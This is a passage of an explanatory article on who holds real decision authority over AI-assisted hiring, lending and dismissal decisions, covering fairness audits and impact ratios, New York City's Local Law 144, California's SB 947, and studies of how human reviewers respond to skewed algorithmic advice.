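# Who Holds Decision Authority over AI-Assisted Decisions inside Organisations

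## Two questions about an AI-assisted decision: who made it, and was it fair

An AI-assisted decision is one in which a software tool supplies a score, ranking, classification or recommendation about a person or case. Employers use such tools to hire and dismiss, banks to lend, health insurers to decide on care, and public agencies to choose which families to investigate. In many of these settings, someone in the organisation confirms or changes the tool's output before it takes effect.

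One question about an AI-assisted decision is who had the power to make it and who answers for it. Another is whether the results treat groups of people fairly. Evidence on one question does not settle the other. A manager's signature on a hiring decision does not show whether women or older applicants fare worse. An employer could also publish statistics showing no such disparity even if nobody had read an applicant's file.

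*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a hiring example that illustrates both questions. Applicants record themselves answering interview questions. One part of the tool transcribes the answers, and another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, produces a fit score from 0 to 100 per cent. A hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to interview in person, but she may ignore them. Poor audio is known to cause transcription errors, which can lower the score. The errors are worse when the applicant's first language is not English.

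Suppose an applicant with a strong accent scores 41 and the manager does not invite her to interview. The manager formally rejected her, but if the manager had one afternoon to review 300 recordings and simply invited everyone who scored above 70, whoever chose that cutoff largely made the decision. Other applicants with the same accent may also have lost interviews because of the transcription fault, and nobody will see that pattern from her file alone.

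### Authority on paper and in practice

Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision, which may come from law, a contract or an organisation's own rules. Real authority is effective control over the decision, whoever holds the formal right. The economists Aghion and Tirole drew the distinction in these terms in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), which later economic models of delegation build on. They argue that real authority depends on who has the information. A superior who has the right to decide but knows little about the case tends to go along with whoever knows more.

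Aghion and Tirole list overload, urgency and the way the organisation measures performance among the things that determine how much real authority a subordinate has. These factors also apply when a scoring tool takes the subordinate's place. The manager with 300 recordings has the right to disregard any score but no means of knowing which ones to disregard. The analogy is limited because a tool, unlike a subordinate, has no aims. The control the manager loses goes to the people who built and configured the tool, who may never have considered a case like the one she is deciding.

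In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) suggest that machine outputs can acquire authority through delegation and organisational rules, even though the machine has no human understanding of its role. They treat this as a matter for empirical study, which seems right, because two offices with the same software can differ in whether a score controls the outcome.

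The scope of a person's authority also matters. Authority over the case is the power to settle one person's outcome, even against the tool's recommendation. Authority over the rule is the power to choose the tool, its cut-offs and the conditions for exceptions. In the interview example, the manager has authority over the case, but others have authority over the rule. A human resources group defines the hiring process, and Gaube and colleagues also give a technician and the compliance officers the power to stop the scoring module altogether. The manager can overrule the tool for one applicant whose accent confused the transcription, but to help the next forty, whose files may go to other managers, she would have to persuade someone to change the rule.

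Dividing the work this way makes practical sense because the manager sees individuals and the technician sees totals, but it also creates gaps. When Gaube and colleagues wrote down the roles and decision thresholds for their hiring example, they found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between the two people the organisation had formally designated as overseers.

### Who answers for the decision

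Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. This definition follows Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of European Union governance whose terms carry over easily to companies. In Bovens's terms, the actor is the person or organisation that must explain the decision, and the forum is whoever can ask questions and pass judgement, such as a superior, a court, an audit office or a journalist.

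Scholars disagree about that last condition, and some consider reporting and debate enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of consequences, arguing that without it the actor is only volunteering information. He counts damaging publicity as a consequence, along with fines and dismissal. Transparency alone does not meet his definition, because a company that posts its tool's statistics on a website has not obliged itself to answer to anyone in particular.

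Several forums can demand an account of the same hiring decision. The manager answers to her group leader, the employer to a court, and the supplier of the tool to a client who can cancel the contract. The definition does not require that the person who answers also controlled the outcome. In practice, people sometimes answer for outcomes they did not control, or control outcomes without having to answer for them.

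A manager who may have to justify 200 rejections, but had neither the time nor the data to question any of them, is accountable without real authority. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight arrangements that give people the responsibility but not the agency to prevent harm, and of overseers who become scapegoats for failures that began with designers or the organisation. An analyst who raises the cut-off from 60 to 70 has real authority, since he may reject more applications in a minute than the manager does in a year. He is not accountable for that decision if no superior, court or regulator ever asks him about it.

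*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) recounts how Houston's school district used a supplier's proprietary algorithm to rate teachers by the growth in their pupils' test scores, and relied on the ratings for decisions ranging from dismissals to merit pay. The district held formal authority over its staff, but neither it nor the teachers could find out how the software arrived at a rating, so it could not have explained one to a teacher who asked. The teachers won in court about a decade after the algorithm was introduced, and the district stopped using it.

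### What a fairness review measures

A fairness review checks whether a tool's outputs, or the final decisions, differ unjustifiably between groups. In American hiring, reviewers commonly begin with selection rates. A group's selection rate is the number of people selected from the group divided by the number who applied. The impact ratio compares that rate with the rate of the group that fared best:

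**impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often**

If an employer selects 20 per cent of one group and 15 per cent of another, the impact ratio for the second group is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. A ratio of 1 means equal selection rates. New York City's audit rule for hiring tools uses this ratio.

The usual threshold comes from federal guidelines of 1978. Under the "four-fifths rule" in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. They would therefore generally treat the ratio of 0.75 above as evidence of adverse impact, but not a ratio of 0.85.

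The rule is a crude guide because the ratio ignores how many applicants there were. If an employer picks four of five applicants from one group and three of five from another, the ratio is 0.75, but a single different choice would have made it 1. A low ratio also does not prove that anyone broke the law. The National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) describes adverse-impact analysis as a statistical method that can support claims of either disparate treatment (intentional discrimination) or disparate impact (a neutral-looking practice that falls more heavily on a protected group). An employer can answer a disparate-impact claim by showing that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and the claimant can reply that a less discriminatory alternative exists. The definition of a fairness review allows for that argument by including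 the word "unjustifiably".

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces federal law against job discrimination, including the main statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Its *Title VII and AI* (2023) discusses how that statute may apply to selection tools that use AI. According to Mondaq's *EEOC Releases New AI Guidance For Employers* (2023), the EEOC's non-binding advice was that employers are responsible for the adverse impact of tools they buy and should not rely on a supplier's own studies. An employer could therefore be answerable for a formula it had not written and perhaps could not inspect.

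The federal four-fifths threshold may not last much longer. The National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) reports that on 16 October 2026 the EEOC sent a final rule to the White House office that reviews regulations. The rule would withdraw the interpretive parts of the agency's guidelines, and the EEOC's agenda projected an effective date in January 2027. The Labor Department had already rescinded its own version for federal contractors, effective 26 October. That version repeats the four-fifths wording in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013). The four-fifths calculation will stay useful whatever happens to the guidelines, because liability for disparate impact comes from Title VII itself, which an agency cannot repeal.

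A reviewer must also choose whether to measure the tool's recommendations or the organisation's final selections. Kun describes a review of recommendations at pymetrics, a company that built screening models for employers and tested each one against the four-fifths rule before delivering it. In 2020 an outside team audited the company, checking, among other things, whether it had implemented the test correctly, whether demographic data had leaked into the models' training, and whether an attacker could corrupt the process. The company passed, subject to stated limitations. The audit covered the models as pymetrics supplied them, but not what clients' managers did with the recommendations.

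Checking only final decisions, by contrast, can hide a fault in the tool. Suppose a tool recommends 100 of the 500 people in one group and 60 of the 500 in another, and managers add 25 people from the second group whom the tool had wrongly passed over. The second group's final selection rate is 0.85 of the first's, and the fault won't appear in the final statistics until those managers leave. The federal guidelines allow agencies, in unusual circumstances, to ask an employer to evaluate the individual components of its selection process. An organisation that has figures for both the tool's recommendations and the final decisions has little reason to wait for such a request before evaluating the tool.

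### Four outcomes from one screening round

In an invented example, an employer receives 500 applications from group A and 500 from group B. A tool screens them and recommends 100 people from A and 90 from B, which gives selection rates of 20 and 18 per cent and an impact ratio of 0.90. Managers have the formal right to accept or reject any recommendation. The table shows three things that might happen next, and a fourth case in which the employer had bought a different tool. Where managers read the files, they read all 1,000 and can add people as well as remove them, and a separate check has found that they catch most of the tool's mistakes.

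| What happens | Selected from A and B | Impact ratio | Fairness review | Authority test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff confirm the tool's list unread | 100 and 90 | 0.90 | Pass | Fail |
| Managers read the files and reject 10 from A and 30 from B | 90 and 60 | 0.67 | Fail | Pass |
| Managers read the files and reject 12 from A and 10 from B, for documented reasons | 88 and 80 | 0.91 | Pass | Pass |
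| A different tool recommends 100 and 60, and staff confirm the list unread | 100 and 60 | 0.60 | Fail | Fail |

When staff confirm the list unread, the process still passes a fairness review because its ratio of 0.90 is above the four-fifths threshold. But the managers, who hold the formal authority and will have to answer for the result, decided nothing. The ratio also does not show whether an applicant lost the job because the tool misread her employment history, an error no one had a chance to catch.

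The managers who reject 10 people from A and 30 from B clearly exercise authority. They turn down 10 per cent of the recommended applicants from A and 33 per cent of those from B, which lowers the ratio from 0.90 to 0.67. An audit of the tool alone would still show 0.90, so an employer that relied on it would file a clean report on an unequal result. The managers may have sound reasons for the 30 rejections, but they now have to give them, and they can be asked to because they made the decisions themselves.

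The managers document 12 rejections in one recommended group and 10 in the other, which are nearly equal shares of the two groups (12 and 11 per cent). The final ratio is therefore almost the same as the one on the unread list (0.91 against 0.90), so it cannot show whether anybody exercised judgement.

In the last row, the tool produces the disparity and the managers pass it on. Telling them to be fairer would do little, because they did not look at the cases. Whoever has authority over the rule can address the disparity by replacing the tool or changing its settings. Separately, whoever controls the managers' time can give them enough of it to read the cases.

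The assumption that managers read all 1,000 files matters a great deal here. If they had read only the 190 recommended ones, they would have had authority only over those cases. The tool's cut-off would have decided the other 810, and rejecting people from the shortlist, however carefully, would not have helped anyone wrongly left off it.

### How to test for authority

An authority test checks whether the designated people can change the outcome, and whether they do so when the tool is wrong. It requires evidence about the conditions in which they work as well as about overrides, which are human decisions that depart from the tool's recommendation.

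Overseers first need access to information, because a manager who sees a score of 41 but no recording has nothing to check the score against. Gaube and colleagues ask whether overseers have the relevant information, whether they can notice it, and whether they interpret it correctly. An interface can fail at any of these points. They also caution that explanations of a tool's output, which suppliers often offer as the solution, do not guarantee that overseers will understand the output or intervene reliably.

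Time is easier to measure, because an investigator can calculate it from staffing records without interviewing anyone. A manager who must review 1,000 files in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each, which is too little time for meaningful human review, whatever the written policy says.

Whether managers can really depart from the tool's recommendation depends on whether the software lets them override it and whether they need a superior's consent to do so. If a manager who overrides the tool must write a page of justification and is blamed if the new employee fails, while a colleague who follows the tool faces neither burden, most people will learn to follow it. Gaube and colleagues list willingness to act as a condition for effective intervention, and they point to productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs.

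People may defer to a machine even under good conditions. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available information shows that the advice is wrong. A manager who watches a fluent, well-argued interview and still rejects the applicant because the screen shows 41 may be displaying this bias, and more access to information will not help her. The term does not cover a manager who cannot open the recording, whose problem can be fixed by giving her access.

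Organisations often have only one measure available, the override rate, which is the share of recommendations that staff reverse. A low rate may mean that staff are rubber-stamping the recommendations, or that the tool is good and they have little to correct. A high rate does not prove that staff are exercising judgement, because they may be reversing sound advice. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which recommendations were wrong.

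An organisation can test whether reviewers catch wrong recommendations by planting some. Staff outside the review team take files on which experienced assessors agree, attach the wrong recommendation to each, and mix them into the ordinary work. Each file must contain the evidence that contradicts the recommendation, and the organisers must correct any wrong outcomes afterwards so that no applicant suffers from the exercise.

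In another invented example, two teams each review 1,000 recommendations, 20 of which are planted errors. Each team overrides 20 recommendations, an override rate of 2 per cent. The first team catches 2 of the planted errors and reverses 18 sound recommendations, while the second catches 18 errors and reverses 2 sound recommendations. The override rate does not show that the first team caught only 10 per cent of the planted errors and the second 90 per cent, or that the first reversed nine times as many sound recommendations.

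The two kinds of override therefore need separate counts. Gaube and colleagues treat the monitoring of AI as a signal detection task, in which overseers gather cues until the evidence warrants stepping in. Success then means both intervening when something is wrong and holding back when nothing is. A team that reversed every decision would catch all 20 planted errors, and would get a perfect score if only caught errors were counted.

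Twenty planted errors are a small sample, but they are enough to distinguish a team that catches 2 from one that catches 18. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for those catch rates are about 1 to 32 per cent and 68 to 99 per cent. Distinguishing a team that catches 12 from one that catches 14 would take far more files. The planted errors also have to resemble the tool's real ones. Reviewers who spot a surgeon's CV with a recommendation for a junior clerk's post might still miss a bad transcript, and reviewers who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual.

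A good result is also evidence of authority only over individual cases. The team that caught 18 errors may have no say in which tool the employer buys or where the cut-off lies. To find out who decides these things, an investigator has to look beyond the case files and ask who last changed the settings, who approved the change, and who could have refused it.

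## Hiring and firing laws in New York City and California

New York City and California both regulate software that helps employers make decisions about staff. The city's Local Law 144 requires employers to have certain hiring and promotion tools tested for differences between groups. California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, requires a human check on certain disciplinary decisions and dismissals. The main duties under both laws depend on how heavily the employer relies on the tool, which the employer is the first to judge.

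### The annual bias audit in New York City

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) regulates employers' use of "automated employment decision tools". The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since 5 July 2023. Under DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days' notice before using the tool on them. These duties cover promotions, early screening and final hiring decisions, but not searches for people who have yet to apply.

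The auditor must not work for the employer or the supplier, have a financial interest in either, or have helped to build or operate the tool. The auditor calculates selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, so that Black women, for example, are counted as a separate group. The audit need not cover age or disability, and the auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data.

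This law does not require employers to act on a bad audit result. DCWP says they need not stop using a tool whose audit suggests a disparate impact, but that federal, state and city discrimination laws still apply. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* connects the audits with an amendment to the state's human rights law, under which an employer with a poor ratio may have to show that the tool is consistent with business necessity and that no less discriminatory practice would serve the same purpose.

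The city therefore relies on other authorities and on claimants to act on what employers publish, but federal action has become less certain. The EEOC is preparing to withdraw the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, and Executive Order 14281 (2025) called the whole theory of disparate-impact liability into question. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) described the order's effect on employment discrimination policy as still unclear. The city's own rules have been more stable. In August 2026, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still directed employers to the 2023 rule and guidance and listed no amendment.

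Employers are responsible for the audit, even though most lease their tools from suppliers. *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study of how employers responded to the law, explains that a city has power over employers within its borders but not over software companies based elsewhere. An employer may therefore have to publish a poor ratio for a model that only its supplier can change.

### How managers' discretion can take a tool outside the law

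The audit duty applies only to a tool that "substantially assists or replaces" discretionary decision-making. The City of New York defines the phrase in its rules, and a tool qualifies if the employer does any one of the following:

- relies solely on the tool's score, ranking or other simplified output;
- gives that output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

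Suppose two employers buy the same screening tool. The first gives the tool's score a weight of 40 per cent and the interview and references 30 per cent each, so it needs an audit because the score counts for more than any other factor. The second gives the score 30 per cent and the interview and references 35 per cent each, so it needs no audit if the score never overrules anyone's conclusion. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the difference is entirely organisational and depends on how each employer describes its own process.

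The stated weights may also differ greatly from each factor's actual effect on the outcome. An employer might rank applicants by adding 40 per cent of the tool's score to 60 per cent of a manager's rating. If busy managers rate nearly everyone between 70 and 75, while the tool's scores run from 20 to 95, differences in the managers' ratings change most applicants' totals by at most 3 points, but differences in the tool's scores can change them by 30. The tool's scores then largely determine the ranking, even though the employer can truthfully say that the manager's rating has the greater weight.

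Local Law 144 exempts tools that managers merely consult, but an employer can claim the exemption without showing that its managers ever depart from the tool's score. Managers who have formal authority but defer to the tool in practice could pass its errors on to every applicant, without anyone having to calculate an impact ratio. There is still a reasonable case for the exemption, because a skewed score does less damage if managers really do decide, and audit money is better spent where the tool matters most.

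Consumer Reports' *New Research* says companies are essentially left to decide whether the law covers their tools. Some have misread the law in their own favour. *Null Compliance* found statements telling applicants that the company did not rely solely on such tools, but that does not exempt a company, because the law also covers a tool given more weight than any other factor. Another employer prefaced its published bias audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not covered.

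### What 391 employers published

*Null Compliance* studied the law's effects in its first months. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the findings and invited employers to correct them.

Researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers in the sample that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (about 5 per cent) had posted an audit report. The sample came largely from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional work and may not represent, say, retail or warehouse hiring.

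The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no report might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool carried too little weight in decisions for the law to apply. It might still have been looking for an auditor, or have posted the report where a student could not find it in half an hour. It might also have paid for an audit and withheld the results, which would be a violation. Because outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, the researchers could count the employers that had complied but could not establish how many had not, a situation they called "null compliance".

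Of 26 firms that answered the researchers' follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them, which suggests that employers often decide they are not covered. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. Neither the researchers nor applicants could check any of these answers.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but this does not show that hiring tools in New York are generally fair, because employers had reasons to withhold bad results. A rejected applicant's lawyer can use a published ratio below 0.8 as evidence, and the damages could exceed the city's fines, which the researchers put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. In a companion study, auditors told interviewers that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit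 and then declined to publish it. The researchers also knew of one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8, but they could not establish why, and the employer did not respond to them.

### The State Comptroller's audit of the city

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces Local Law 144 against employers. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the agency's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

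DCWP found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. The violations are unproven, and one company could account for several. Even so, the gap is hard to attribute to a difference of opinion, because DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office on possible violations.

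The agency mostly waited for complaints, and few reached it. When the auditors called the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75 per cent of their calls were misdirected. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of the violation. An applicant who got through would still have needed to know that a tool had been used on her and that it had influenced the decision enough for the law to apply, which only the employer could tell her.

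DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better routing of complaints and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that did not depend on complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the auditors had found.

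All 32 companies had already published an audit, so neither the city's review nor the Comptroller's second look at it tested the much larger group of employers that had published nothing. To test those employers, an investigator would need to see how managers use the scores. The demonstrations and interviews that DCWP has now agreed to could help, but the agency will seldom request them without a process for choosing employers that nobody has complained about.

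### How an overall pass can hide disparities between jobs

An employer that commissions an audit may still learn little about any particular job. DCWP lets an employer rely on data pooled from several companies using the same tool if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. Those companies may have been hiring for different kinds of positions.

Sarah Bana, one of the authors of *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, explains the difficulty in HRD's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. She imagines a model that favours one group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

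| Job | Recommended from group A | Recommended from group B | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 350 of 500 (70%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 0.71, for group B |
| Finance | 250 of 500 (50%) | 350 of 500 (70%) | 0.71, for group A |
| Both together | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 1.00 |

The pooled figures are equal for both groups, but the tool falls below the four-fifths threshold in each job. Someone from group A who wants to work in finance gains nothing if the tool would have recommended her for the warehouse.

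Bommasani and colleagues found disparities of this kind in real data. They obtained 4.2 million applications made between December 2018 and December 2022 to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Every application had gone through models built by pymetrics, the company whose screening models passed an outside audit in 2020. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and planning ability, and a model for each position scored their play from 0 to 1. The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5.

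Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants, the lowest rate among the four main racial groups. The impact ratio is 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold. The researchers also examined each position separately and counted it as showing adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. They corrected for multiple tests because some of the hundreds of positions would fail by chance.

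On this measure, 10.6 per cent of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, who had sent 25.9 per cent of their applications to those positions. For Asian applicants, 5.3 per cent of positions showed adverse impact, and those positions had received 14.7 per cent of their applications. If the models had recommended these groups at the same rate as the most favoured group in each of those positions, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

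In 2020, the outside auditors confirmed that the seven models they inspected were constrained during training to avoid adverse impact. The later study was a harder test because it covered the results of using hundreds of models on actual applicants.

The study's findings on both fairness and authority are limited. Only about 40 per cent of applicants reported their race, and many applied from outside the United States. The researchers did not show that anyone broke the law, because they could not tell whether the games predicted good work or whether a less discriminatory model would have served employers as well. They also did not know what hiring managers did with the recommendations.

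Formally, the employers decided whom to hire. They influenced the model mainly by choosing at least 50 current employees whose play it would learn to recognise. Positions drew an average of 2,404 applications each, and about 42 per cent, or roughly 1,000 people per position, received a "do not recommend" result. Bommasani and colleagues thought staff could not feasibly read so many files and treated this result as equivalent to rejection. Their assumption about who held real authority is plausible, but they did not measure it.

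Some applicants repeatedly failed to get a recommendation from pymetrics as they applied to different employers. The company kept each person's results for 330 days and reused them for later applications. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent were never recommended, which is more than would be expected if the ten outcomes were independent. Comparing group averages will not reveal this pattern when the people affected come from several groups. No single manager could have noticed it either, because each saw only the applications to their own company.

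### What California's SB 947 requires

California's legislature started instead from the question of who made the decision. SB 947, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, covers tools that reduce data to a score, classification or recommendation and that assist or replace human discretion, according to the text reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). Its main duties apply to discipline and dismissal, not to hiring or promotion.

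An employer may not rely solely on such a tool to discipline or dismiss an employee. The wording resembles the European Union's rule on solely automated decisions, but the California statute also regulates decisions in which a person takes part. If the employer "primarily relies" on the tool's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If that person cannot do so, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for the decision, though it could still dismiss the employee on other grounds.

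The evidence that counts includes supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews, and witness interviews, which may include online customer reviews. The reviewer may also use the data that produced the score. An earlier version was stricter and, according to a California Legislature analysis, required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation" and compile supporting information. The final text does not contain the words "independent investigation".

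That change weakens the check considerably. A reviewer who compares a score with its own inputs can find an arithmetical mistake or a file attached to the wrong person, but misleading inputs will still match the score, so the comparison will not expose them. The statute also sets no minimum for the reviewer's training, time or seniority, and it does not prevent the manager who wants the dismissal from doing the corroboration herself.

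When an employer has relied primarily on a tool, it must tell the employee in a separate written notice, delivered at the same time as the decision. The notice must confirm that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. It must also state that the employer may not retaliate against employees who use their rights, and give contact details for someone who can answer questions, who need not be the reviewer. On request, the employer must supply a "meaningful, objective description" of the employee's data that the tool used.

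The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. In a case about sole reliance or corroboration, once someone shows that the employer used a tool, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the tool or that it followed the rules. This is an advantage over New York, where an employer's view of its own process usually goes unchallenged. However, the clause shifts the burden of proof after a showing that a tool was used for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", and "deactivation" is a term from earlier drafts that the legislature removed elsewhere. An employer might argue that the burden does not shift in an ordinary dismissal.

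SB 947 forbids employers to use a tool to violate civil rights law or to infer an employee's protected status, but it does not require any comparison between groups. If a tool marked down older employees across the company, each reviewer could corroborate the individual files she handled without seeing the pattern.

### The veto of SB 7 and the dispute over "primarily relies"

SB 947 followed an earlier bill by Senator Jerry McNerney, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025), which passed both chambers in September 2025. Newsom vetoed that bill, and the veto stood. McNerney introduced SB 947 on 2 February 2026. Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026) describes the new bill as a response to the veto.

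The first bill went much further. The version that a California Assembly committee analysed required employers to notify workers before using a tool for almost any employment decision other than hiring, and barred them from relying solely or primarily on one for discipline or dismissal. The law that Newsom signed requires no advance notice and allows primary reliance, subject to a human check. Legislators narrowed SB 947 further before passing it. They removed workers' right to sue on their own behalf, replaced a right to a copy of 12 months of data with a right to a description, and removed the deactivation of workers' accounts from the scope of the main duties.

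They did not define "primarily relies", although the corroboration, the notice and the right to the data description all depend on it. It could mean, as in New York, that the tool had more weight than any other criterion, or it could mean that the employer would have decided differently without the tool. Suppose a score counts for 40 per cent of a dismissal decision and two supervisors' opinions for 30 per cent each, but both supervisors recommended dismissal before the score existed. The employer primarily relied on the tool under the first reading but not the second, because the employee would have lost her job anyway.

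An employer that decides it did not rely primarily on the tool sends no notice. The employee is the person most likely to complain, but without a notice she may never learn that a score was involved. The burden of proof helps only after a case has begun.

The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill, according to a California Legislature (2026) analysis, while hospitals opposed it through a coalition, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. Employers objected to the law's breadth and the extra work. Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* (2026) warned that the definition in the introduced bill could cover performance platforms, scheduling software and tools that predict who is likely to leave. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) described the duties as a new layer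 on top of existing regulations. The final text partly addresses that complaint by exempting employers that give the notice from substantially similar notice rules in other state laws, except privacy regulations.

An article in the National Law Review, written from the workers' side, welcomed the law but criticised its enforcement. Employees cannot sue under it for lost wages or emotional distress. According to the article, they may sue for penalties on the state's behalf under another California statute, but this would not compensate them for losing a job. The criticism seems justified. For a large employer, a $500 penalty may be less than the cost of having a senior manager and a lawyer spend an hour or two carefully reviewing one dismissal.

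### One productivity score under both laws

A hypothetical insurer with claims offices in Manhattan and Los Angeles allows a direct comparison of the laws. A machine-learning tool gives each employee a productivity score from 0 to 100, based on claims closed, errors, and time inactive at the computer. The company uses the score first for promotions and then, after July 2027, for dismissals.

| Use of the score | Manhattan, under Local Law 144 | Los Angeles, under SB 947 |
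|---|---|---|
| Promotion, with the score given the most weight | Annual audit, published results and notice | No human review required |
| Promotion, with the score given less weight than a manager's rating | No audit, unless the score overrules other conclusions | No human review required |
| Dismissal, relying primarily on the score | No audit | Human corroboration and notice |
| Dismissal, relying primarily on other evidence | No audit | No corroboration or notice, but the employer may have to prove its claim |

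For promotion to team leader, the company shortlists everyone in Manhattan who scores 70 or more. The shortlist includes 90 of 300 men (30 per cent) and 42 of 200 women (21 per cent), an impact ratio of 0.70. The company must publish this ratio but may keep the tool. The next year it drops the cut-off and gives the score a weight of 30 per cent, alongside 40 per cent for the manager's rating and 30 per cent for a written test. With this weighting, the company no longer needs an audit. But if managers see the scores before they write their ratings, the scores may influence 70 per cent of the result.

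The company then begins to dismiss people with very low scores. A claims handler in Los Angeles has a score of 24. For two hours a day she interprets for colleagues with Spanish-speaking customers, and the software records those hours as inactivity. One reviewer sees the inactive hours in her activity log, confirms that the tool calculated the score correctly and approves the dismissal. Another reviewer asks the claims handler's supervisor, learns about the interpreting and concludes that the score is misleading, so the company can no longer use it against the employee. Both reviewers used evidence that the statute accepts, but only the second could have noticed the error.

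The same fault could affect many of her colleagues. Suppose the Los Angeles office dismisses 18 of its 120 Hispanic employees (15 per cent) and 14 of its other 280 employees (5 per cent). Hispanic employees are then three times as likely to lose their jobs, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance. SB 947 does not require anyone to calculate these rates. An auditor who applied the usual impact ratio to the employees who kept their jobs could also miss the problem, because 85 per cent divided by 95 per cent is 0.89, which passes the four-fifths rule. The company would have to compare the dismissal rates and then check what the software counts as inactivity.

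## A European Commission experiment on overriding hiring and lending advice

California's SB 947 relies on a human reviewer to catch a misleading score, and New York City's Local Law 144 exempts tools that managers merely consult. Whether either arrangement protects anyone depends on how people respond to skewed advice. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, tested this on 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, as reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues gave some participants advice from a tool that used applicants' gender and nationality, gave others advice from a tool that did not, and had the rest decide without a tool.

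### The applicants, the tools and the choices

In February 2023 the researchers recruited 528 people (274 in Italy and 254 in Germany) to play applicants. Each applicant did two tasks. As a stand-in for a job, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. As a stand-in for a loan, they received 100 experimental units (worth €4.30), invested them in a project that returned 300, and chose how much to send back to the lender. On average they completed 61 sums and sent back 108 units.

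The researchers trained four models on these results, a "generic" and a "fair" one for each task. Each model predicted whether an applicant would be among the top 30 per cent of performers. The fair models used age, education, income and an "interview score", which came from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The generic models also used gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

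The generic models were right about 91.7 per cent of the time for lending and 91.3 per cent for hiring. Both fair models were right 84.5 per cent of the time. A model that rejected everyone would have been right about 70 per cent of the time. The researchers had no separate test data and caution that the models might do worse on new people.

The researchers built the "fair" model by leaving out gender and nationality, after established bias-correction software failed to give satisfactory results for both at the same time. The name "fair" overstates what this achieves, because leaving out gender does not guarantee equal results for men and women. If the women in a sample earn less, a model that gives higher scores for higher income will tend to grade them lower even without using their gender.

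That summer, each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. The researchers paid them according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed. In the hiring version, a professional received 4 units for each sum the person hired had solved correctly, and that person received a wage of 100 units. In the lending version, the professional received whatever the borrower had sent back. Average earnings were €6.00 for hiring and €4.40 for lending.

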